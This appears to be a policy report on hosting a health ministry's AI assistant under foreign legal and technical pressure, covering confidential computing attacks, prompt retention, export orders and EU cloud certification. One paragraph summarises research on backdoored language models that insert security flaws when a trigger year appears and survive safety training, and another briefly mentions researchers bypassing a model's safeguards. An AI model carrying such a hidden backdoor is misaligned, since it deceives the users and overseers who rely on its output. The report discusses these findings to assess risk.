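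Attestation is a good defence against a dishonest cloud operator but a weaker one against a government that has the chip maker's help. Eisoldt and colleagues note that every valid attestation on an AMD chip depends on a master signing key that AMD keeps private. If a state could make AMD misuse its signing keys, a customer might accept a false machine as genuine. No such case has become public.

It is unclear whether American law allows such an order. The closest precedent involves Apple, whose iPhones accept only software that Apple has signed. In February 2016 a judge in California ordered the company to write and sign software to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the next month after finding another way in. A judge in New York rejected a similar request during that time, and the question never reached a higher court.

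A Section 702 directive to a chip maker seems an unlikely route, because the company normally has no access to chips it has sold. But governments can also persuade companies without an order. The US government agreed in August 2025 to take about a tenth of Intel's shares, though without a board seat.

The attestation service is easier to replace. Intel offers its own, Intel Trust Authority, to customers including sovereign clouds. According to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), it can check the processor and an Nvidia accelerator together, independently of the cloud provider. But the ministry would still depend on Intel, and another country would have a new way to interrupt the ministry's system, because its key server would stop releasing keys if it stopped receiving the results of the checks. The ministry could do the checking itself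 with open-source tools and stored copies of the chipmakers' certificates.

Customers who use confidential computing often still have to trust the cloud provider, because it writes the software. Eisoldt and colleagues examined the confidential computing services that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were selling in early 2025 and concluded that all three kept control over critical parts of the software that customers must trust.

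Microsoft's virtual machines could not request an attestation directly from the chip. They went through a closed-source Microsoft layer, which requested the attestation once at start-up and kept a copy. Customers received a fingerprint of software whose source code they could not see, so they had no fingerprint of their own to compare it with. Microsoft was developing an open-source version of this layer but did not yet use it in the service.

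Customers of Amazon's AMD-based service could get the statement directly from the chip and check the start-up program, which is open source. But the fingerprint did not cover the operating system, and a closed-source Amazon tool modified it before launch. The providers may have improved their services since, so the ministry should ask for the current design.

Amazon also sells protection based on Nitro, its own hardware and hypervisor. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro out of their study because Amazon both makes and operates it, so customers still have to trust the operator. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud runs on Nitro. Its assurance that staff can't enter customers' machines may well be true, but customers have to rely on Amazon alone for that protection.

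Each update changes the fingerprint, so the ministry would have to approve every new version before its key server accepted it. That gives the ministry a veto that ordinary cloud customers lack, though it still needs people who can judge what an update contains.

According to *Double Blind Evals*, users can be very confident if they assume that the cloud provider and the chip maker have too little reason to collude against them. Two American companies might have no commercial reason to collude, but the same government can give orders to both. A customer worried about a foreign state therefore needs the provider and the chip maker to answer to different states, not just be different companies.

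### Attacks that researchers have published

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that exposed physical custody as a serious gap in confidential computing. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all required physical access to the server, and between them they defeated protections from both Intel and AMD.

The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025 by researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked against the current generation of Intel's and AMD's confidential computing technology. SecurityWeek reports that it also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's accelerators, because this relies on the protected virtual machine on the processor.

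The vendors replied that they had never promised their products would resist such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change the company's earlier statement that these physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025), AMD also called them out of scope and said it planned no fix. The British chip designer Arm had given a similar answer about Battering RAM, according to The Hacker News (2025).

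This reply is fair to customers who fear other tenants on the same server or hackers on the internet, because neither can normally touch the machine. AMD's published description of SEV-SNP also lists what the technology does not cover. But Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat such protections are supposed to guard against. For sovereign hosting, his objection is stronger than the reply, because the provider owns the building and employs the technicians. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers named law enforcement, rogue employees, and people who handle parts during manufacture or shipping among those who might get physical access.

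Another attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who controls a server's software and has brief, one-time access to its hardware can undermine both Intel's and AMD's protection. On Intel's, the attacker can also forge the attestation. The paper lists compulsion by law enforcement or governments as one way an attacker could get this access. The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing.

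Attacks that need only control of the server's software matter more, because an operator has that control every day. Two such attacks on AMD processors became public in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor, and Mior requires control of the server's start-up firmware as well. Either could expose data inside a protected virtual machine, and Mior could also make the attestation describe the wrong software. In a laboratory test, Mior read and changed memory in all 1,000 attempts.

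AMD treats these as flaws in its product and has issued fixes dated 12 August, three months before the attacks became public. It planned to send server makers the full updates later, in November for Skyfall and December for Mior, so some machines are probably still unprotected. The ministry can't update a provider's server, but its key server can refuse to release keys to a chip that reports old firmware.

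Vendors sometimes fix flaws they never promised to protect against. In December 2025 AMD released a fix for a flaw that required physical access to exploit, although the company considered the flaw outside the product's promises. AMD describes the fix as an additional layer of defence in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Customers can press vendors for such fixes, but they have no right to expect them.

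Attestation also does not show where a machine is, which sovereign hosting depends on. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The research found that a customer could check a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one, because attestation checks the software and not the location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected a WhatsApp feature from Meta and a product from the German company Edgeless Systems. An internet standards group is working on the problem.

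Some attestations can identify the individual chip, so a customer could keep a list of chips it knows to be in Frankfurt. Eisoldt and colleagues found that on Amazon's AMD-based service, the signature identified only the provider, not the chip, because Amazon wants to be able to move customers' machines around. A customer can't use that kind of attestation to confirm a promise of data residency.

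### Can a provider hand over what it cannot read?

Cloud companies often answer worries about foreign orders by saying they cannot hand over what they cannot read. This is largely true of files the customer encrypted before uploading. The CLOUD Act doesn't make providers decrypt data, and the Cologne scholars doubted that a provider without the keys controls the data. A state that wanted to read the files would have to get the key from the customer or break into the customer's systems.

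Encryption fails as a safeguard when the provider has the key, even briefly. In 2013 US investigators wanted data about one customer of Lavabit, a small American email company. A federal court ordered the company to hand over the key that protected all its customers' connections and fined it $5,000 a day until it did. Lavabit's owner closed the service, and an appeals court upheld the penalty the next year.

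External key management gives partial protection. An order for stored files would yield only encrypted data, but the provider's software can have the files decrypted during normal operation. A Section 702 directive also covers future communications, and it can require the provider to supply all the "information, facilities, or assistance" that the collection needs. The provider could copy a user's question when its own machine reads it.

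If confidential computing works as claimed, a provider cannot hand over data without attacking its own product. An administrator can no longer copy a machine's memory in a few minutes on a manager's instruction. Someone would have to exploit a flaw or tamper with a server, several people would probably know about it, and a mistake might show up in the ministry's checks. This makes routine or large-scale reading of the data much less likely.

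Confidential computing protects less against a state willing to go to some trouble to get one official's questions. No published ruling settles whether the "assistance" a provider must give could include tampering with its own hardware. American wiretap law contains a similar duty to help, and in 2003 a federal appeals court refused to enforce it against a company that ran an in-car communication service, because the FBI's eavesdropping had disabled the service's emergency functions. That ruling would protect a provider less if the collection didn't disrupt its service. An intelligence agency that got into the building on its own would not need to order the provider to help.

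The claim also covers only content. A provider that can't read the questions still knows which hospital connected, when, how often and how much data it sent. Microsoft used business records of this sort to draw conclusions about an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud. A state can also try to make a provider redesign its system so that the data becomes readable, as Britain did with its notice to Apple.

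### Files and questions at the ministry

Customer-held keys are the best protection available to the ministry for patient files in storage, and they work with all four hosting arrangements. Client-side encryption suits backups and old records that nobody needs to search. The ministry should keep the keys in its own building or with a European company with no foreign parent. It also has to keep spare copies of the keys, because files can't be decrypted if their key is lost. The search index should also be encrypted with customer-held keys, since an index of medical notes contains much of the information in them.

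The live assistant also needs confidential computing, with a key server that the ministry runs and attestations that the ministry checks itself. With open-source software, the ministry or an expert it hired could calculate the expected fingerprint independently. If the ministry buys a finished AI service instead, it depends on the provider for meaningful attestations, and a general statement that the service uses confidential computing is not enough. Protected memory also does not help if the software inside it writes doctors' questions to a log that the provider can read.

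These techniques reduce the ministry's exposure most in a foreign provider's local region, where the provider could otherwise read everything. But the companies that make the chip, write much of the software and house the machine may all be subject to American orders. The same is largely true of a local subsidiary, although staff in Germany would have to take part in any tampering and could be breaking German law by doing so.

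A licensed local operator divides control better. A French company would have custody of the servers, while the chips and most of the software would still be American. The US government could put pressure on the suppliers, but the published physical attacks would need someone inside the French data centre. French police could enter the building, but they would find encrypted data unless the ministry released the keys. No single foreign government could easily give orders to everyone whose help it needed, though the licensor's updates would remain a way in.

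A fully local host is unlikely to receive foreign orders, so confidential computing mostly protects against the host's own staff. The protection is still worth losing a few per cent of speed, because a smaller host may vet its staff less thoroughly, and without it one administrator recruited by a foreign service could read every question put to the system. If the ministry ran the machines itself, it could reasonably spend the money on guarding its own server room instead.

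These protections don't keep the assistant running. Eisoldt and colleagues exclude interruptions from their analysis because the provider can always stop a protected machine. The extra parts can also fail. If the ministry's key server broke down on a Sunday night, doctors would lose the assistant even though the provider had done nothing wrong. The ministry would need a second key server at another site and staff who could restart it.

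## What changes when the hosted system is an AI model

A ministry can encrypt stored patient files with its own keys, but doctors create new records every time they ask an AI assistant a question, and the model has to read the text to answer. A foreign company that never received the patient database could still receive much of it in pieces through these questions. The government of the developer's country can also restrict the model itself, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.

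### What the assistant holds

The prompt, or text sent to the model, contains the doctor's question and the passages the search program picked from the patient's files. Whoever runs the model therefore sees the passages that matter most to the patient's case, without needing the rest of the file.

| Part | What it contains at the ministry | What a foreign company running the model may keep or see |
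|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Doctors' questions and passages from patient files | Its machines read them, and it may store them |
| Outputs | The model's answers | The same |
| Logs | Copies of prompts and outputs, with times, accounts and errors | Whatever its terms allow, often for 30 days |
| Document store | Patient files and the search index | Nothing if the ministry runs the search, everything if it uploads the files |
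| Fine-tuning data | Example letters or answers for further training | The full set, if the company does the training |
| Model weights | What the model has learned | All of them, if the model is closed |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the customer's own examples, such as past discharge letters. Language models can memorise parts of their training text, and researchers have got some to repeat it word for word. If the ministry fine-tuned a model on real letters, it should therefore guard the new weights as carefully as the letters. If the model were closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private, the ministry usually couldn't take the fine-tuned version to another host.

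### How long companies keep the questions

AI companies store prompts and outputs partly to catch misuse. Software scans them for signs of crimes such as hacking, and staff may read the suspicious ones. Ordinary hospital use could trigger this abuse monitoring, because doctors ask about lethal doses and injuries from violence.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists a different retention rule for each product. When customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models through the application programming interface (API), OpenAI removes their inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the customer's administrators choose how long to keep conversations, and OpenAI removes deleted ones within 30 days. Both rules exempt data that the law requires OpenAI to keep. API customers can also request "zero data retention", under which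 OpenAI never logs their inputs and outputs.

The ministry would want zero data retention, but the most capable models may not be available on those terms. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the change "carries real costs for us with customers". A ministry that insisted on zero retention might have had to use an older model.

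Buying the model through a cloud provider can change who monitors its use. As of 2025, Microsoft kept prompts sent to OpenAI's models on Azure for up to 30 days, used reviewers in the European Economic Area for European deployments, and let approved customers opt out of human review. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, that the model makers can't see their prompts. The ministry would need to check that this still holds for a model whose maker requires prompts to be retained. It should also check whether the model maker can see prompts handled by a local operator such as Delos, because local staff could run the servers while abuse reports went to the model maker.

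### A court order to stop deleting

On 13 May 2025 an American magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted from then on. The New York Times and other news publishers, which were suing the company for copyright infringement, had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get articles without paying would be more likely to delete those conversations.

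The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. Customers with such an agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. The order also did not affect ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, or ChatGPT Enterprise, whose exclusion Wang confirmed at a hearing on 27 May.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had no evidence for their theory about deletion and that compliance would take months of engineering. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they might be infringing copyright.

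The two sides later agreed to end the preservation duty as of 26 September, and the court approved the agreement on 9 October. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, also shows that the duty had covered European users. It frees OpenAI from keeping the stored logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, a release that would have been unnecessary if the order had never applied to them. For about four and a half months, OpenAI had kept conversations that Europeans believed they had deleted.

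Under the agreement's one exception to the European release, OpenAI must keep the logs of accounts linked to websites the publishers named, wherever the requests come from. A few of those sites have Spanish or British domain names.

OpenAI's corporate structure made no difference, although its policy on police requests had described users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland as customers of its Irish company, under Irish law (OpenAI, 2024). When users asked whether the American order broke the GDPR, the company said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

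OpenAI did not have to hand over the conversations it preserved. It stored them separately and let only a small legal and security team open them. But because they had not been deleted, a warrant could reach them. In a related dispute over logs that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way, Stein ruled in January 2026 that the company must give the publishers 20 million chat logs, with identifying details removed. He rejected the argument that this would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

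The order came from a publishers' lawsuit that involved neither European hospitals nor a government request for data, but it bears directly on the ministry's contract. OpenAI had told the court that API customers could choose where the servers were located, but the exemptions depended on the product and the retention agreement. A judge can suspend a provider's promise to delete prompts after 30 days, even in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the customer. In this case, agreements never to store prompts remained in effect.

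### How often governments ask

Police and other agencies have begun to seek evidence from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures for the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page also covers the first half of 2026.

| Government requests | OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2026 | Anthropic, Jul–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For content, such as prompts and outputs | 75 (data disclosed in 62) | 146 | 2 (data disclosed in both) |
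| For other data, such as names and email addresses | 224 (data disclosed in 146) | 620 | 20 (data disclosed in 7) |
| Emergencies | 10 (data disclosed in 1) | 28 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content nearly doubled within six months, and requests for other data nearly tripled. The totals remain small for a service that 800 million people were using every week in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). OpenAI disclosed content in more than four out of five cases in late 2025, so users can't expect the company to refuse a police request. OpenAI (2026) promises to release data only in response to valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety.

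The tables don't separate countries, or hospitals from private users, so they don't show whether an American agency has asked for a foreign public body's prompts. They also leave out civil lawsuits, although the preservation order affected far more people than all these requests together. Anthropic reports its national security orders for 2024 only as a range of 0–99, so it may have received none.

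### Where a model was made and where it runs

A buyer who asks whether a Chinese or an American model is safe is usually asking both who may get the prompts and who shapes the model. Access to the prompts depends on the company that runs the model and the states that can give that company orders. The company that made the model determined what it learned and decides whether there will be a next version.

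*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) mentions that South Korea's data protection authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad without the required safeguards. DeepSeek also publishes model weights. A hospital that ran those weights on its own servers would send DeepSeek nothing, so China's National Intelligence Law could not make the company hand over the hospital's questions. But if the ministry ran a French model on an American cloud in Paris, American authorities could order the cloud provider to hand over the prompts.

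A model's origin matters more for its answers. According to Yew and colleagues, GPT-4 spurred Korean efforts to build local models when it described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which conflicts with Seoul's position. A medical assistant could have a more mundane bias, such as preferring American treatment guidelines and drug names.

A model's maker could also hide harmful behavior in its weights. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. No case of a state ordering such sabotage in a published model has become public. The ministry can limit the damage by giving the model no internet connection and no power to change records. These limits would stop it from leaking files but not from recommending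 a wrong dose.

### Three arrangements for the ministry

The ministry could send prompts to a closed foreign model over the network, have a closed foreign model installed in a local cloud, or download an open-weight model and run it with a local host.

| | Closed model over the network | Closed model in a local cloud | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The developer and its cloud suppliers | The developer, with a copy on the cloud's machines | The ministry or its host, like anyone else who downloads them |
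| Who can read prompts? | The developer, or the cloud company that runs the model for it | The cloud operator, and the developer if logs or support cases go to it | Administrators at the ministry or its host |
| Who can stop the service? | The developer or its government, within hours | The cloud operator, the developer through its licence, or the developer's government | Nobody abroad, while the machines work |
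| Who can stop updates? | The developer | The developer | The developer can stop publishing, but others can adapt the version they have |

Confidential computing can hide the prompts from administrators in all three cases, within the limits of the hardware. It can also hide a closed model's weights from the local operator, which is one reason a developer might agree to install them.

The local cloud is the hardest arrangement to judge because the term covers different kinds of hosting. With an American provider's Frankfurt region, the ministry gains little compared with the network connection. With a licensed operator such as Delos or S3NS, local staff could keep the prompts in the country, but the ministry could not inspect the model, move it elsewhere or keep it after the licence ended.

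Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a "sovereign" AI sale transfers. They compare these sales to the concessions that once gave American and British companies control of oil in the Middle East. As they admit, the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies wanted a resource the host country had, while AI companies present themselves as supplying one. But it fits the licensed model, since the ministry would own the building and rent what is inside it.

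### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company switched both models off for every customer.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

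Hosting in European data centres did not protect access. Amazon revoked access "for all users in all regions" of Bedrock, according to its notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that European governments, companies and research institutions with access to Mythos lost it without warning, as did NATO. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one.

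On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. The government then lifted the controls, and on 1 July Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). At that point Mythos 5 was cleared only for American organisations (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

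The sanctions on the International Criminal Court targeted named officials, whereas this order applied to every foreigner regardless of conduct. Its legal basis is contested. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export law assumes something crosses a border, while the weights of such models typically stay on American servers and only the ability to use them goes abroad. It is unsettled whether existing law allows the government to treat that access as an export. Anthropic complied before objecting, so customers had no service during the legal dispute.

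A ministry whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost it that Friday night. It could have switched quickly to one of Anthropic's other models, which kept working, but only if its staff had already tested the assistant on one of them. A closed model installed with a local operator might have kept running, since Anthropic could not have switched it off remotely. But Lutnick's letter also covered re-exports, so an operator that kept running the model might have risked American penalties, and SAP or Thales would have had a lot to lose.

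The June order was not an isolated case. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun choosing which companies and organizations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

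China has proposed controls that work almost the other way round. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of restricted exports that includes 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A European customer could still send prompts to a Chinese company's servers, but the company might need permission to install a closed model in Europe.

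China's draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), but developers could get automatic licences to publish future ones openly, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Models that developers have already published stay exempt, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 November. Because developers would still need a licence for future models, Beijing could later start refusing them.

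The US government has so far not restricted open-weight models. Reddie attributes this to the fact that a model cannot be contained once anyone can download it. The strongest argument for the open-weight arrangement is that no later order can take back a copy the ministry already has.

### What an open model costs in ability

Open-weight models are somewhat less capable than the best closed models. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind, and the best American one about six.

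A lag of a few months is short by the standards of public procurement. A model slightly behind the best closed ones is probably good enough to summarise a patient's file, and the quality of the search program may matter more than the lag. The lag could do more harm in difficult diagnoses. Benchmarks are a poor guide to how well models handle clinical notes in French or Polish, so the ministry should run its own tests on both open and closed models. A ministry that ruled out Chinese models on principle would probably have to accept a longer lag, although a model run locally sends no data to its maker.

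Hardware may be the larger expense. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. An Nvidia B200 accelerator has about 190 gigabytes of memory, so the ministry would need at least 11 of them, or two standard eight-accelerator servers, just to hold the weights. Storing the weights at half a byte each would reduce that to one server, usually with a small loss of quality. Smaller open models need much less hardware. The ministry would also need people to maintain the system and check its answers, work that a closed provider partly includes in its price.

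### Reach through the chips

Those accelerators are almost certainly American designs, which gives the United States leverage over a data centre even when no American company runs it. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls says the rule aims to stop these companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026).

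Whether the rule applies depends on the chips and the tenant, so it also covers a French-owned data centre in Lyon. The ministry's assistant wouldn't itself need a licence. But if the host also rented a large block of accelerators to a Chinese-owned company without permission, it could face American penalties and struggle to buy more chips, leaving the ministry with a host that couldn't expand. The ministry should ask prospective hosts who their other big customers are.

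The same rule makes locally owned hosting harder in some countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need licences, except for qualifying companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. A Brazilian host may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same city does not need.

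None of this lets Washington turn off chips already in use. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. An open model on installed servers would keep running until the hardware wore out, and Washington could apply pressure when the ministry needed replacements. The rule could also affect the models themselves. Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models and have been renting American chips in other countries. If they lose that access, a French hospital may have to wait longer for the next version.

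## Certificates and procurement rules that grade sovereignty

A hospital's purchasing office can rarely find out on its own who owns a hosting provider's parent company, where the provider's engineers work or how long its software would keep working without an American supplier. Governments have begun turning those questions into tests that a provider must pass before it can sell to sensitive public customers. France has run such a test since 2016. The European Commission tried a scoring system in 2025, and in June 2026 it proposed a law that would grade cloud services for the whole EU.

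### SecNumCloud

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, grants its SecNumCloud qualification to individual cloud services, so one company may sell both qualified and unqualified ones. Most of the rules cover ordinary security, such as access rights and backups. Version 3.2, from March 2022, added protection against foreign law. LSTI, a firm that evaluates candidates, describes the addition in *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* as a major legal component covering how providers are set up and who holds their shares.

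ANSSI's SecNumCloud rulebook, *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), requires a provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU country. A single non-EU company may hold at most 24% of the provider's capital or votes, and non-EU companies together may hold at most 39%. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the directors.

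The provider must also store and process customers' data in the EU and run the service from there. Support staff elsewhere may help customers if the provider lists what they can do and supervises them from the EU. A supplier from outside the EU must have no technical means of getting the data, including logs and administrators' identities. The provider must also be able to carry on without that supplier. S3NS could therefore qualify while running Google's software.

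The caps restrict who can own a provider but not where it can do business. OVHcloud sells qualified services and still faces charges in Canada, although no public information links that case to data in a qualified service.

ANSSI does not present the qualification as complete protection. Its head, Vincent Strubel, has warned that qualified services could stop receiving foreign updates. The agency's guide for sensitive systems, *Recommandations pour l’hébergement dans le cloud*, excludes classified systems and says some systems don't belong in the cloud at all. The qualification covers only the cloud service, so if the health ministry ran a closed American AI model on a qualified cloud, the model's developer could still end the licence.

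### The EU certificate that lost its sovereignty clauses

France wanted similar rules across the EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a draft cloud certification scheme, known as EUCS, in December 2020. Later drafts reserved the highest grade for providers with EU headquarters and no controlling foreign owner. The Netherlands and several other countries objected, and the March 2024 draft dropped those clauses and only required providers to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied to them. Airbus, Orange, Deutsche Telekom and other European companies protested in an open letter the next month.

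In June 2026 the European Commission acknowledged that the EU had still not adopted the scheme and promised to resume work on it. The Commission now argues that certificates under the EU's Cybersecurity Act suit technical criteria but not concerns about foreign control. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark had long resisted France on this, but Propp reports that most of the northern sceptics had come to agree with France by 2026.

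### Scoring the Commission's own cloud contract

While the certificate stalled, the European Commission wrote a test for its own purchases, the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which accompanied a tender for up to €180 million of cloud services for EU institutions. The framework has eight objectives, including legal exposure, operations, supply chain and environmental sustainability, and five assurance levels, from SEAL-0 (exclusive foreign control) to SEAL-4 (complete EU control).

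Bidders answered 43 questions. Nine were about the companies involved, and 19 applied separately to every technical layer, such as storage and networks, so that a foreign dependency in one layer would show up. Each answer earned points and corresponded to a SEAL level. A bidder's overall level was its lowest level in any objective, and the Commission rejected anyone below SEAL-2. It compared the remaining bids using a weighted score based on their points. Exposure to foreign law counted for 10% of that score and the supply chain for 20%.

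Under the lowest-level rule, a bidder below the minimum could not make up for a foreign owner with green electricity. Above the minimum, the score is an average, which allows such trade-offs.

The minimum, SEAL-2, was modest. According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a SEAL-2 service keeps running after a break with its technology supplier but may lose updates and security patches. For protection from foreign law, SEAL-2 accepts "isolation by creating separate entities". The Cologne scholars concluded that a separate German company would not stop an American court from ordering its parent to produce data, so this criterion probably overstates the protection a subsidiary provides.

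The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system* reports that the Commission chose four providers in April 2026 and published a clarification after questions about how it had applied the framework. The Commission acknowledged that nobody can realistically reach SEAL-4, because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. It also acknowledged that it had relied on bidders' self-declarations, which took a great deal of work to check.

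### Four levels for the whole EU

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make a similar test binding. Public bodies could normally buy only cloud services that a national authority had recognised at one of four levels, and the more sensitive ones would need at least Level 2. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the criteria. Agence Europe reports the Commission's estimate of how many public-sector uses would need each level.

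| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed if the provider proves that it prevents foreign access and disruption | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | Barred |
| Staff and support | Support from outside the EU allowed with safeguards | In the EU | In the EU, with EU citizens as staff | In the EU, with EU citizens as staff |
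| Foreign software | Allowed | Allowed with code audits and a plan for replacing it | Allowed with code audits and a plan for replacing it | Allowed only if no foreign company effectively controls its development |
| Who checks | The provider declares, and a national authority reviews | An independent auditor, then a national authority | An independent auditor, then a national authority | An independent auditor, then a national authority |
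| Estimated share of uses | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |

Level 1 mainly governs where data is stored, so an American court could still order a provider's parent company to hand it over. Level 2 addresses foreign orders and shutdowns but lets a provider with a foreign parent try to prove that it is protected from them. Level 3 rules out foreign parents, and Level 4 also covers dependence on foreign software suppliers. The annexes exclude hardware, so even a Level 4 service could run entirely on American accelerators.

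The levels also grade clouds and barely cover AI models. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 came nine days after the Commission published its proposal. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* treats the order as a demonstration of the dependency that worried the Commission. From Level 2 up, the proposal would bar anyone from using a public body's data to train a foreign company's AI system. But the criteria don't mention model weights. It is also unclear whether a model would count as software that needs a replacement plan, so a ministry on a Level 3 cloud might still lose its AI assistant overnight.

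The percentages are rough and come mostly from discussions with three public authorities. They are shares of uses, not of spending, and a few defence systems could cost more than hundreds of small payroll systems.

Each country would have to assess its public services within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, to decide which need Levels 2 to 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered too low. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, lists healthcare among the sectors where bodies that contribute to public order could use only Levels 2 to 4. The health ministry's AI assistant would therefore probably need at least Level 2, while its staff holiday calendar might stay at Level 1.

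If a service had to move, the ministry would have at most 12 months, which is short compared with the years France's health data platform spent preparing to leave Microsoft. The Commission estimates the cost for a large administration such as a ministry at €16.6–18.6 million over five years, according to Agence Europe.

None of this is law yet. The European Commission's proposal needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, which had not agreed a text by early December 2026. The institutions aim to finish by the end of 2027, and the Commission expects the rules to take effect around early 2029. National assessments would follow about a year later, so the ministry might not have to move anything before 2030. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, approved the supporting analysis only in its third opinion (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*).

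### Can an American-owned provider reach Level 2?

The Commission would let a foreign-controlled provider pass if it can demonstrate that no foreign state interferes. This would be difficult to prove. The evidence auditors should request includes proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customers' data or for an interruption of service. The requirement covers encrypted data, so a provider could not pass merely because the customer held the keys.

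An American company's ordinary Frankfurt region would almost certainly fail, because the parent can copy the files even if it can't read them. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has a better case, because an auditor applying EU law might accept that its German companies are legally unable to comply with an American order. An American judge might still hold Amazon in contempt, and the certificate would not protect it from the fine. Microsoft's refusal to give French senators a guarantee suggests that a company's lawyers would be reluctant to sign such a statement.

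Sanctions are slightly easier to guard against. American rules on Cuba and Iran directly bind the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Most other American sanctions programmes do not, although they bar the parent company and its staff from helping a subsidiary serve a sanctioned person. Under those programmes, a German subsidiary that needed nothing from its American parent could in principle keep serving a sanctioned judge, but it could then face sanctions itself.

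Even Level 1 could be a problem for foreign-controlled providers, which must guarantee that their home country has no law requiring them to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Propp thinks American rules on reporting cyber incidents may conflict with this requirement.

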